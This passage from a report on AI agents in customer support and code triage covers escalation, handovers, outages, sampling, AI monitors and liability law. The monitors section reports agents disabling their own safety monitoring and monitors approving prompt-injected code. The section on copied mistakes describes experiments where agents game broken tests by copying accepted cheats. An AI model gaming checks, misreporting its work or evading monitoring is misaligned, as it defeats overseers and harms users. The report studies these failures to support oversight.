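When there are too few people to take every handoff, the cases with the highest expected loss should go first, even if the agent is less sure about others. If a mistake would cost $40 and the agent is 70% sure, the expected loss is $12. If a mistake would cost $400 and the agent is 95% sure, the expected loss is $20, so a human should take this case first. A long queue also raises h, the cost of a handoff, because customers lose time while they wait. If h rises from $6 to $12, the confidence below which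 the agent should hand over a case falls from 85% to 70% for a $40 loss, but only to 97% for a $400 loss. The agent can therefore take back many low-loss cases without taking back many high-loss ones.

### What a good handover passes on

An example chat from Taobao shows what a worker needs to know when taking over from an agent. A customer had paid 653 and received a refund of only 598. The agent replied that the refund had gone through and there was no problem. A worker took over, asked the customer to wait and then asked whether an order number was the right one. By then the customer was writing "Where is my money?" The worker found that the customer had left a service fee out of the refund request, and refunded the rest.

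A good handover would have given the order number, both amounts and the agent's mistaken reply to the worker, who could then have looked for the missing 55 at once. It should also include the reason for the escalation, which Tech With RJ's program records. A worker will read a case differently if they know it was escalated for possible fraud rather than because the agent failed twice.

The list of actions the agent has already completed is especially important. If the agent issued a refund just before handing over and the worker doesn't know, the customer may get two. A developer needs to know which files the agent changed and which tests it ran. The software should take this list from the log of tool calls, not from the agent's description of what it did.

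An agent's summary saves the worker from reading a long transcript, but it can also pass on the agent's misunderstanding. In one of Kaddour and colleagues' coding tasks, a model estimated a 45% chance of success before seeing any solution and 82% after seeing a plausible but wrong one. A well-written summary may reassure people just as easily. The worker should be able to see the customer's own words alongside the summary, which should clearly separate the agent's conclusions from the facts it looked up.

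### When an agent fails to escalate

The test in *SCOPE* (2026) counts a reply as an escalation if it transfers the customer to a person, opens a ticket for a specialist or tells the customer that a person will get in touch. A reply that gives only a phone number, an email address or a link to a general support page does not count, and it leaves the customer to start again. The test checks only the text of the reply, so an agent could pass it by promising a call that nobody has arranged. A deployer should also check that a ticket exists.

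The agent may also correctly decide to escalate when the connection to human staff is broken. On April 14, 2026, a database table behind Fin reached the largest number it could store, about 2.1 billion, and Fin stopped answering customers in Intercom's US region. The unanswered conversations stayed in each company's inbox for staff to handle (Intercom, 2026). After about an hour, an emergency fix let Fin answer again, but for the next 40 minutes it could not pass a customer to a person when asked. According to Intercom's live updates, the voice version ended calls with an error message when it should have handed them over.

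For customers who needed a person, the partial recovery may have been worse than the complete failure. While Fin was silent, staff could see their waiting messages. Once Fin was answering again, these customers could be stuck with an agent that had no way to hand them to a person. Maven AGI, another vendor of support agents, had a similar fault. According to Pingoru's *Maven AGI incident* (2026), some voice calls failed to escalate for about an hour and a half on March 19, while the rest of the voice service worked normally.

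A broken handover to a human is easy to miss if a company only checks whether its agent is replying. When customers can't reach a human, more conversations end without one, which looks like an improvement. An alarm for an unusually low number of escalations would catch this, and so would a test customer that asks for a person every few minutes. If a handover fails, the software should put the case in a queue and tell the customer so, instead of letting the agent carry on.

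### When the model service is down

On the morning of September 3, 2026, US time, ChatGPT, Claude and SpaceXAI's Grok all had outages. OpenAI reported elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex on its status page. Pulsetic's copy of the notice, *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026), lists the incident from 14:58 to 16:55 UTC. The Claude outage lasted from 13:26 to 16:23 UTC, according to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026). eWeek's *ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, and Gemini Hit by Rare Overlapping Outages* reports that the three providers' incidents overlapped for more than an hour and that Grok's lasted more than three and a half hours.

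Anthropic blamed an infrastructure problem and OpenAI blamed a routing error, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). SpaceXAI reported an outage at its computing centre in Memphis that also affected "compute partners". Nobody has publicly confirmed a common cause.

The Claude outage also affected companies that build products on the model. Pingoru's *Cursor incident* (2026) records that Cursor warned its users of failed agent turns caused by the fault at Anthropic. If an agent stops partway through a task, it may have issued a refund without recording it, or changed only one of two files that have to match. A deployer needs a record of each completed step so that the agent or a person can continue without repeating any.

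Many companies plan to switch to another provider's model if theirs fails, which can work well when only one provider fails. In June 2025, Intercom moved Fin to another provider after about 18 minutes of slow responses and errors, according to IsDown's *Outage in Intercom US* (2025). During an outage like September's, the second provider may be down too. According to Notebookcheck (2026), two subscriptions protect a user only if the services don't depend on the same thing. It suggests keeping a smaller model that runs on the user's own hardware.

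A backup model also needs its own escalation settings. Because models differ so much in how readily they escalate, a company that switches without testing could suddenly send its staff far more cases, or almost none. If the backup is very small, its stated confidence may be useless, and the company should rely on rules about subjects and actions instead.

When the model fails, a company can rarely send every case to humans. Suppose the 10,000 daily cases arrive evenly over ten hours and all 45 workers are on duty. During a three-hour outage, 3,000 cases arrive and the workers can handle about 1,000. The company has to choose which customers wait, so it helps to have rules that sort cases by subject and run in ordinary software that works without the model. These rules can send a report of a stolen card to a worker at once, and send customers asking about opening hours a link to the help page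 and a message that replies are slow.

When a model is unavailable, bug triage and routine code changes can usually wait until it is working again. A label that arrives three hours late does little harm, so a project has no good reason to skip its usual checks to keep work moving. If the unavailable model is the one that approves an agent's actions, those actions should wait or go to a person. An agent that treated a missing answer as approval could take actions that nobody had checked.

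## Checking the work after it is done

Escalation rules catch only the cases that look doubtful in advance. Everything else takes effect at once, so the deployer has to find mistakes afterwards and limit the harm they do in the meantime. The table lists the usual ways to do this and the premise each one supports.

| Measure | How it works | Premise it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Random samples | People check a share of the finished work | Errors are noticed soon |
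| Weighted samples | People check more of the risky work | The larger errors are noticed soon |
| Alarms on totals | Software warns staff when, say, refunds per hour look unusual | Errors with a shared cause are noticed soon |
| Rate limits | Software caps the number of actions in a period | The total harm stays small |
| Staged release | A new version serves a few customers first | A shared fault reaches few people, so errors behave more as if they were independent |
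| Rollback | Staff restore an earlier state | Errors are reversible |
| Stop switch | Staff halt the agent and cancel its pending actions | Errors stay contained |

None of these supports the premise that the deployer bears the consequences of the errors. A company can learn within an hour that its agent gave 50 customers a wrong deadline and still leave those customers to deal with the consequences.

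### How much a random sample can show

If a team checks n replies at random and the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample, which is approximately

p = 3/n.

If a team checks 300 answers and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The team still can't rule out a rate of 0.9%, which would mean 90 wrong answers in every 10,000.

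By the same arithmetic, finding an error through random checks costs far more when the error is rare. If an error occurs once in 10,000 cases, a team needs about 30,000 random checks to have a 95% chance of finding it. At $3 a check, that costs $90,000. An error that occurs in one reply in ten takes only 29 checks, or $87, for the same chance.

These figures assume that the checker recognises every error. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, says that when a trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them, as well as how many patients they studied. If checkers recognise only 39% of errors, as the programmers did in the experiment with hidden defects, the number of checks needed rises from 30,000 to about 77,000.

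A sample with no errors is stronger evidence the more items it contains, whatever share of the work they represent. If both check 1% of their replies, a shop that sends 100 a day needs 300 days to collect 300 checks, while a bank that sends 100,000 a day collects 1,000 on the first day.

The share of work a team checks affects how much harm an error does before anyone sees it. If the team checks a random 1% of the work as the agent finishes it, a recurring error will happen 100 times on average before it turns up in the sample, with a 5% chance of happening about 300 times or more. The average loss before discovery is a tolerable $1,000 if each error costs $10, but $50,000 if each costs $500.

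### Applying this to Meta's password resets

The Maine Attorney General's register lists 20,225 people for the Meta takeovers, or roughly 450 a day over about 45 days. If Meta had checked a random 1% of password resets, the sample would have had about a 99% chance (1 − 0.99⁴⁵⁰) of including at least one of the 450 abusive resets on a given day.

This assumes the abuse was evenly spread, and it probably wasn't. The Next Web reports that hackers shared the technique through Telegram channels, which suggests it started slowly and picked up later. If there were only ten abusive resets a day at first, a 1% sample would have had about an even chance of including one in the first week.

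There may also have been more abusive resets than Meta counted. According to its *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, it counted only accounts without two-factor authentication. On accounts with two-factor authentication, a thief could receive a reset link and still fail to log in, and a checker could have spotted those resets too.

A checker might not have recognised an abusive reset, because the record would show a customer who asked for a link and got one. That looks like good service unless the checker can also see which address was already on the account.

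### Checking more of the risky work

In the earlier example, 10,000 support conversations contain 70 critical errors, all of them among the 500 conversations about deadlines and eligibility. If a team checks 200 conversations at random, its sample will include 1.4 critical errors on average. If it instead takes 150 of the 200 from the conversations about deadlines and eligibility and the other 50 from the remaining 9,500, its sample will include about 21.

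A weighted sample exaggerates the overall error rate unless the team corrects for the weights. Suppose reviewers find 30 errors of any kind in the 150 risky conversations and one in the 50 ordinary ones. The uncorrected rate is 31 errors in 200 checks, or 15.5%. But each risky check represents 3.3 conversations and each ordinary check represents 190, so the estimate for all 10,000 is 100 + 190 = 290 errors, or 2.9%. This estimate is very rough because most of it comes from the single error in the ordinary conversations.

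The team should choose some checks purely at random, because it can only add extra checks for risks it already knows about. For example, a company that considers one-line changes safe would not add extra checks for a one-line change to how long it keeps backups.

### Why complaints mislead

Complaints take almost no effort to collect, and every customer can make one. But they come only from people who know that something went wrong and think it is worth reporting.

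An agent might make 100 refund errors a week, underpaying 50 customers and overpaying 50. If 40% of the underpaid customers complain and none of the overpaid ones do, the company receives 20 complaints. It might respond by telling the agent to be more generous. If the agent then underpays 10 customers and overpays 150, complaints fall from 20 to 4 while errors rise from 100 to 160.

*Missing data as data* uses burglaries to illustrate the problem of silence. If 99% of a city's residents answer a survey and none reports a burglary, burglary must at least be rare there. If only 10% answer, the same result is much weaker evidence of that. When a support system makes it hard to reach a person, as users told 404 Media that Meta's did, the company hears from fewer of the people it has harmed, so its figures look better.

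Drug regulators have a similar problem with voluntary reports of side effects from doctors and patients. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance advises companies against estimating how common a side effect is from the number of these reports, and points them to the rule of three instead. A deployer can likewise treat a sudden rise in complaints as a good reason to investigate, but needs a sample of the agent's work to learn how often it is wrong.

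### Alarms on totals

A company whose agent normally issues 100 refunds an hour can set an alarm for an unusual total. If the refunds are independent, the hourly total has a standard deviation of about 10, so an alarm set at 130 will go off by chance only once every few weeks. A fault that doubles the number of refunds will trigger the alarm within an hour, but one that sends five of the usual refunds to the wrong people each hour won't, because the total stays the same.

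Real refunds are less regular than this. They cluster after holidays and faulty deliveries, so the company would have to raise the alarm's threshold or compare each hour with the same hour in earlier weeks. Even a crude alarm is useful because it catches errors that share a cause and arrive together.

It is unclear whether an alarm on resets per day would have helped Meta. If the assistant normally handled 1,000 resets a day, another 450 would have been obvious. If it handled 50,000, they would have added less than 1%, too little to distinguish from normal daily variation.

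The most useful totals to watch are those that should be zero. The number of reset links sent to addresses not on the account should have been zero, so an alarm on that count would have gone off on the first day, however few were sent. The alarm would have had to compare the two addresses separately from the code that failed. A shop could set a similar alarm for refunds larger than the original payment.

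### Limiting the harm before anyone notices

A rate limit reduces the number of actions an agent can take before people correct it, which is the k in Christiano's definition of low stakes. If a triage agent can close at most 20 reports a day and the project notices a fault within ten days, maintainers will have no more than 200 reports to reopen. But an attacker can use up the limit, for example by claiming a shop's whole daily refund budget by noon, so that honest customers have to wait until the next day. A separate limit for each customer helps, but an attacker may open many accounts, so the shop needs an overall limit too.

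In a staged release, the rule of three determines how long each stage should last. If a company has 10,000 conversations a day and gives a new version to 1% of its customers, that version handles 100 conversations on the first day. If staff check all of them and find no critical errors, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, about four times T-Tech's. To rule out an error that occurs once in 1,000 conversations, they need to check 3,000 without finding one, which takes a month at 1% of customers or three days at 10%. Many companies would move to the next stage after a day or two without errors, which is only long enough to reveal the worst faults.

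Staged release can reveal problems that tests miss. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI found unwanted behaviour in one of its models during a limited, monitored internal release. OpenAI halted access, added tests based on the incidents and rebuilt parts of its monitoring before re-releasing the model with restrictions.

Rollback works best when people find the fault early. Half of the verified fixes to agents' merges came within a week. In customer support, restoring the agent's old instructions prevents new wrong answers but doesn't help customers who already have one. If the company logs which document the agent relied on for each reply, it can find everyone who received an answer based on an outdated page and write to them. The correction will reach some of them before they have acted on the answer.

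A stop switch also has to deal with actions the agent has already started. According to its letter, Meta disabled the support tool on the day it discovered the abuse and cancelled every outstanding reset link from the faulty part of the system. Without the cancellation, thieves could have kept using links they already had. Meta also required a security check before anyone could log in to the affected accounts.

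It is less clear that the stop worked immediately. After Meta announced a fix, users reported new takeovers, and The Next Web reported that members of the Telegram channels claimed the method still worked. Some of those users may have been slow to notice an earlier theft, and the hackers had a reason to exaggerate because they were advertising stolen account names for sale. A company can settle the question by making the forbidden request itself after the stop and checking that it fails.

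### AI monitors

People have time to check perhaps 1% of an agent's work, but a second AI model can read all of it. How much that helps depends on how many errors the second model catches. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested three Claude 5.5 models on 90 code changes written by other agents. All 90 had passed the original tests, but 55 were wrong. Opus, the largest model, accepted 67% of the wrong changes at low effort and 45% at high effort, and no other combination of model and setting did better. Across all settings, the reviewers also rejected about 9% of the correct changes.

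Two of the researchers work for a company whose product relies on this kind of review, so they had no obvious reason to make it look weak. But the labels are debatable, because for 32 of the 55 changes labelled wrong, the original task may not have required the behaviour that the stricter tests checked.

At high effort, Opus caught 55% of the faults, compared with the 39% that people caught in a different experiment. Its reviews cost about nine cents each on average across the effort settings. For 1,000 outputs with a 4% error rate, reviews at 10 cents each would cost $100, and the model would flag 22 of the 40 errors and about 86 correct outputs. If having a person check each flag costs $3 and that person always decides correctly, the total is about $424, so this process saves money when the average error costs more than about $19. When people read every output and caught 39% of the errors,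 that threshold was $190.

The 18 errors that get through are harder to deal with, because another AI model would probably miss many of them too. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for this. If one model accepts a share p₁ of false claims, another accepts a share p₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the share that both accept is

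p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both will accept a false claim 0.5% of the time. If the first model also accepts every false claim that the second accepts, the figure is 5%, ten times as high.

Many deployers choose a monitor from a different company, hoping to reduce this overlap. In one of the researchers' tests on 15 open models, errors had an average correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. In the example, those correlations give shared error rates of about 2.9% and 2.2%. Halving the second model's error rate while keeping the correlation at 0.36 would lower the shared rate slightly more, to 1.9%. In the measured results, mixing families made almost no difference. By one method, both models in a pair accepted 9.8% of false claims when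 they were from the same family and 8.9% when they were from different families. By another method, the figures were 8.4% and 8.9%. Deployers should therefore give a monitor's accuracy priority over whether it comes from a different supplier.

A different kind of model may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared general language models with cheaper models built for judging and found that the two kinds made correlated errors, even when the researchers used each vendor's higher-tier version. A cheap monitor can also underrate a strong agent. Kim and colleagues found that AI judges underrate models more accurate than themselves, because a judge that has the wrong answer marks the right one as a mistake.

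Software can find some of the errors that monitors share without human help. It gives each monitor two opposite questions in separate conversations, such as whether a refund is within policy and whether it is outside policy. A monitor that answers yes to both must be wrong about one of them. In an example from Gorbett and colleagues, two models both accept the false statement in 10 of 100 such pairs, and in six of those they also accept the true statement. Software can detect the six contradictions, but it can't distinguish the other four errors from correct answers.

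*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) found that models judge an action as safer or more correct when it appears earlier in the conversation as their own work. In one setting, this made a monitor five times as likely to approve code that followed a prompt injection. Giving the model more time to reason did not reliably help. Telling a model that it had written the code had little effect, so the bias comes from continuing the same conversation. Deployers can avoid much of it by starting a new conversation for the check. They should also test the monitor on work the same model has just produced, because tests on stored examples from elsewhere make monitors look better than they are.

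Even the agent's own model can be a useful monitor if it is set up well. *Broken by Default* (2026) took 89 pieces of AI-written code with proven security flaws and asked the model that had written each one to review it. The models recognised 70 of the 89 as flawed. Every piece had a flaw, so the test doesn't measure how often the models raise false alarms. Running the same model twice may also turn up more problems, since *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) reports an overlap of only 52.2% between findings from the same model.

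A monitor is also unreliable if the agent can switch it off. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents doing routine coding work had weakened the company's safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Deployers should keep the monitor's settings, alarms and logs outside the agent's permissions.

### When agents copy each other's mistakes

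Agents often work from a shared record. Coding agents read code that other agents have merged, and a support agent may look up earlier replies. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) tested whether bad behaviour spreads through such records, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it.

In one experiment, each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the supplied tests was wrong, so correct code would fail. The instructions forbade tricks to pass the test and told agents to stop and explain if they could not finish. When agents using OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna worked alone, 7% cheated. The rate was 94% when agents could read a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, and 4% when the record contained only honest work.

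If the system accepts one agent's cheat and the other 19 agents see it before they submit, about 18 of them will cheat too. A deployer who had measured the 7% cheating rate and assumed that agents cheat independently would expect only one or two cheats from all 20.

Catching a cheat did not always stop other agents from copying it. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw the cheat in the record (34%) also cheated. In another, adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better when they came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record did not show whether the system had accepted the cheat, compared with 82% if it showed that the system had accepted it.

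Vaid offers two explanations, and both are probably partly right. First, agents seem to treat acceptance as permission. When agents read only that the system accepts code that passes the tests, with no example to copy, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. Second, the record gives agents a method that works, which would explain why they copied cheats that the system had rejected.

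This is a problem for any deployer that checks work only afterwards, because a bad result enters the record before anyone looks at it. Removing the result from everything other agents read seems safer than marking it as rejected, although Vaid did not test removal. Handing over to a fresh agent did help. On a new problem with an empty record, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat earlier in the same conversation cheated again. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the 32% among agents that had started with an empty record.

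In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater, the share that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings, the share reached only 12%.

All of these tasks were programming problems with a broken test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. An agent that sorts tickets has less obvious ways to cheat, so the effect there could be much weaker. The effect also varied widely by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Seeing one accepted cheat raised the cheating rate of the OpenAI model gpt-5.6-terra from 17% to 58%. Deployers can run a small version of this experiment by planting a bad example in a copy of their agents' shared record and counting how many agents follow it.

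## Who answers for unreviewed errors, and how they become known

A company that finds its agent's mistakes can stop repeating them, but it may still not compensate customers who have already lost money by acting on them. Whether it has to repay those customers depends on the law and on whether they discover the error and pursue it.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that people who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page where the airline said it did not accept applications after the trip.

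Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee estimated the reduced fare at about $380 each way (all sums in this case are in Canadian dollars). There is no evidence that they discussed when to apply for it. Moffatt bought a ticket to Toronto for $794.98 and, five days later, a ticket home for $845.38. In February 2023, Moffatt emailed the airline a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. An employee admitted that the reply contained "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Air Canada still refused the refund, although it later said it had offered a $200 coupon.

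Moffatt took the claim to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small disputes. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, tribunal member Rivers (2024) treated it as negligent misrepresentation, which has five parts.

| What Moffatt had to prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care | It did, as a company serving a customer |
| The statement was untrue or misleading | The chatbot's reply contradicted the airline's own policy page |
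| The airline was negligent | It had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement | Customers had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another |
| Moffatt lost money as a result | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers wrote that this argument implied the chatbot was a separate legal entity, a description that many accounts of the case wrongly attribute to the airline. He called the argument "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the website, so the airline was responsible for what the chatbot told customers.

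In February 2024, Rivers ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, made up of $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. His calculation contains two $10 addition errors, both in the airline's favour. Based on the prices and taxes he lists, the damages should have been $670.88.

### How far the ruling reaches

The decision does not bind other courts, and parts of it depended on how Air Canada ran its defence. The airline relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never gave the tribunal a copy. A company that submitted a contract with a clear term limiting its liability might do better.

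The customer's reliance also has to be reasonable, and a warning that AI answers may be wrong could weaken that part of a claim. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI for defamation after ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that someone had accused Walters of embezzlement. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a court in the US state of Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the journalist had seen such warnings and did not believe the answer. The case is a weak guide to customer support, though, because a customer who asks an airline about its own fares has a much better reason to trust the answer than a journalist who asks a general chatbot about a stranger.

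Few customers will do what Moffatt did, even when the law is on their side. The case took 15 months from the first flight to the decision, and Moffatt had saved a screenshot as evidence. Suppose the same wrong answer leads 100 customers to overpay by $650 each, and only one of them wins compensation, of $812. The airline, as the deployer, is legally responsible for all 100 overpayments, but it has collected $65,000 from them and paid back just over 1%.

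Users of free software usually have even less protection. Open-source licences typically provide the program "as is", with no warranty. If a project's triage agent closes a report of a security flaw and attackers later exploit it, the people running the program bear most of the loss.

### California's 15-minute rule

Lawmakers in California and New York City have tried to give customers a way to bypass the AI agent. California's AB 1609 became law on September 28, 2026, and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers businesses with more than $500 million in annual U.S. revenue when they serve customers whose account address is in California.

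According to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1609* (2026), these businesses may not present a chatbot as a human, and must disclose that it is artificial if a reasonable person would probably be misled. During business hours, they must give customers a simple way to ask for a person. When a customer asks, the business must make a good faith effort to either connect them within 15 minutes or offer an appointment within one business day. Once the customer has reached someone, the business must try to keep each hold under 15 minutes and the total wait under an hour.

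The appointment option makes the law much weaker than a 15-minute guarantee. If a company's support desk closes at weekends, a customer who reports a stolen card on Friday afternoon could lawfully get an appointment on Monday. An earlier version, described by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, let the customer choose between an appointment and a connection as soon as feasible, but the final text does not.

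Lawmakers also loosened the time limit, which was five minutes when the Office of Assemblymember Zbur (2026) announced the bill. They dropped a requirement that companies run a complaints process for customers who could not reach a person, as the successive versions summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1609* (2026) show. Those complaints would have been useful evidence of how often handovers fail.

The law does not cover services that have a free version, even if users can pay for extras. The people who lost their Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant would therefore probably have had no right under it to reach a human. The law also excuses delays caused by technology outages, and it exempts hospitals' communications about care and billing, credit reporting agencies, and some telephone and water services.

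Only public prosecutors can enforce the law, so customers can't sue under it. The maximum penalty is $5,000 for a first violation and $10,000 for each later one, but the law does not specify how to count violations. If 1,000 customers wait too long, the maximum is $9,995,000 if a court counts each customer as a violation, or $5,000 if it counts the whole episode as one. CalChamber (2026), writing for a coalition of business groups, asked lawmakers to rule out penalties for each customer or call, but they did not. A company can show good faith by using "commercially reasonable and practicable standards" designed to comply, which may protect it from most penalties for occasional delays.

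CalChamber also asked whether any employee would qualify, or only one able to resolve the problem. The final law defines a customer service agent as a person who provides direct service or support, but doesn't require that the person be able to resolve the problem. A company could connect a customer within five minutes to someone who has no authority to issue a refund.

### New York City's proposal

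New York City proposed its own rule on October 20, 2026. Sundaram (2026) reports in *NYC proposes crackdown down on AI customer service chatbots* that it would apply to any company doing business in the city whose customer service is wholly or "substantially all" automated. That includes traditional phone menus as well as AI agents. Fines would be $525 for a first violation, $1,050 for a second and $3,500 for each later one. The city scheduled a public hearing for November 19.

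City officials called the proposal the first of its kind in the country, although California had enacted AB 1609 three weeks earlier. The New York rule does go further by covering wrong answers as well as access to a person. A business that promises customer service and then repeatedly and unreasonably gives people irrelevant or erroneous information would be engaging in a deceptive practice, according to Chatbots Behaving Badly's *Your Bot Answered. Nobody Helped*. Depending on how the city interprets "repeatedly", the rule might cover a wrong answer given to hundreds of customers but not a single wrong answer like the one Moffatt received. Failing to tell customers at the start that they are dealing with an automated system would also be deceptive, according to Ashurst Perkins Coie's *New York City proposes rules for automated customer service*.

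The draft rule is more flexible than the account in Gold (2026), *Mamdani takes on AI chatbot 'doom loops' in New York*, which describes it as requiring a quick connection to a human when a chatbot can't help. The city would presume that a business offering no route to a person is breaking the rule, but the business could try to prove otherwise. An acceptable route is a single step, such as pressing 0, that puts the customer in a queue and gives an estimated wait. When nobody is available or the queue is unreasonably long, the business could offer one of seven alternatives, including an email address or a callback.

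Even the weakest of these would help some people. One member of the public told the city they had spent more than four minutes shouting at a pharmacy's automated phone system just to leave a message about a prescription.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires little of ordinary support bots. Under Article 50, which has applied since August 2, 2026, the provider of an AI system that talks to people must make sure they know it is an AI, unless that is obvious. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name, so a shop that buys a ready-made support agent often does not have this duty. The Act does not give the shop's customers a right to reach a person or to receive correct answers.

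Article 50 would not apply to a triage agent that only labels bug reports, because the agent does not interact with the people who file them. It probably would apply if the agent also asked those people questions.

The Act has much stricter rules for "high-risk" systems, including human oversight, record-keeping and reporting serious incidents to regulators. High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and sorting emergency calls. A bank's agent that decides who gets a loan would therefore be high-risk, while one that explains card fees is not. The amendments the EU negotiated in 2026 mainly postpone the high-risk rules, so they make little difference to routine support and triage.

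### Whether the benefits justify the cost

The main argument for these laws is that a company counts the money it saves on staff but has little reason to count its customers' time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's bill analysis, *AB 1609 (Zbur)* (2026), makes this point. If a company saves $6 by not having a worker handle a case, and the customer spends an extra half hour getting help, the customer loses time worth $18 at $36 an hour. The company still gains unless the customer leaves, and people can't easily switch water companies. The Office of Assemblymember Zbur argued that delays can also affect people's medication, health care and travel.

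CalChamber objected in June that companies would always have to employ enough people for their busiest moments. It added that workers would put speed ahead of care to meet the time limit, and that a uniform limit would make it harder to prioritize fraud and emergencies. The Reason Foundation's *California bill would impose rigid limits on A.I. customer service chatbots* (2026) had called the earlier five-minute limit too rigid.

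The final law addresses much of this by letting a company connect the customer with the stolen card immediately, book an appointment for someone with a question about an old invoice, and spread a sudden rush over the next business day. CalChamber's point about speed is harder to dismiss, because a worker with a growing queue has a reason to end each conversation quickly.

The rule still costs money. Suppose the company from the earlier example, with 10,000 cases a day, has to hand over 25% of them instead of 20%. It would need about 11 more workers, and the extra 500 cases would cost $3,000 a day at $6 each. If each of those customers would otherwise have wasted half an hour, the handovers save them time worth $9,000 a day. But some people will ask for a human when the agent could have answered in seconds. On these numbers, the rule is worthwhile if at least a third of the extra handovers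 save the customer half an hour.

Fifteen minutes may also be too long to help many people. The Senate committee cites a company's survey of 594 consumers, in which 81% said they would rather wait at least a minute for a person than deal with an AI assistant immediately. Only 16% of that group, or about 13% of everyone surveyed, would wait 11 minutes or more. People may be more patient after an AI agent has failed them, but a company could meet the deadline and still have many customers give up waiting.

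The groups on each side of the California bill have their own interests. A communications workers' union sponsored the bill, which would protect some support jobs, while banks, insurers and technology companies opposed it. Vendors have also begun to adjust. PYMNTS's *California Puts a 15-Minute Clock on AI Customer Service Handoffs* (2026) reports that Zendesk, which sells support software, no longer charges for conversations that a human finishes. This removes one reason for its customers to avoid handovers, but it also means Zendesk earns more when its AI agent finishes the conversation alone.

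A right to reach a person mainly helps people who know they have a problem. Moffatt spoke to an employee on the day of the chatbot's mistake and still acted on the wrong answer, because there was no obvious reason to question it.

### How errors reach the public

Many of the errors described in this report became public because outsiders noticed them. Cursor's users compared emails on Reddit. A hacker's video showed how to take over accounts through Meta's assistant. Reporters exposed the unlawful advice from New York City's chatbot, and Mayor Zohran Mamdani decided in January 2026 to shut it down, calling it "unusable" (Lecher and Honan, 2026, *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot*).

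Several collections bring such cases together, but each has its own rule for what gets in.

| Source | How an error gets in | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Someone submits it, usually with a press report | Errors that nobody publicised |
| State breach notices | The law requires a company to report exposed personal data | Wrong answers, wrong labels and most faulty code |
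| Court and tribunal decisions | Someone sues and the case does not settle | Losses too small to pursue |
| OpenAI's published cases | The company detects the behaviour and discloses it | Anything it did not detect or chose not to publish |

These collections leave out many errors. The AI Incident Database covers AI systems of every kind over many years, and its entry for the altered Cline release is Incident 1680. T-Tech's reviewers found errors in about 1,650 support consultations after its agent launched, so one company's sample contained nearly as many errors as the whole database had entries. Most of T-Tech's errors were probably too minor for a journalist to report, which is why the database can't show how common routine errors are.

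The incidents that become public are often embarrassing or strange. An airline's dispute with a bereaved customer makes a better news story than a triage agent labeling 40 crash reports as minor, even if one of those reports describes a flaw that attackers later use.

### Counts without denominators

An error count is hard to interpret without knowing how many tasks the agent handled. Suppose one company's agent handles a million conversations and gets 1% wrong, while another's handles 10,000 and gets 5% wrong. The first makes 10,000 errors and the second makes 500. If one error in 1,000 reaches the press, the first company will have about ten public incidents and the second will probably have one or none. Someone who compared only the press reports would probably conclude that the first agent is worse, although its error rate is a fifth of the other's.

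The same problem affects trends. If the number of reported incidents doubles in a year while the use of agents triples, the rate per task has fallen, assuming people report the same share of incidents as before. That assumption is doubtful, because journalists may look harder for AI failures once the subject is in the news.

By October 16, 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The cases are useful because the company can see its agents' actions in detail and outsiders can't. But nobody can calculate an error rate from them without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out. The cases also don't show that OpenAI's agents are worse than a competitor's, because a developer that published nothing would have a count of zero however its agents behaved.

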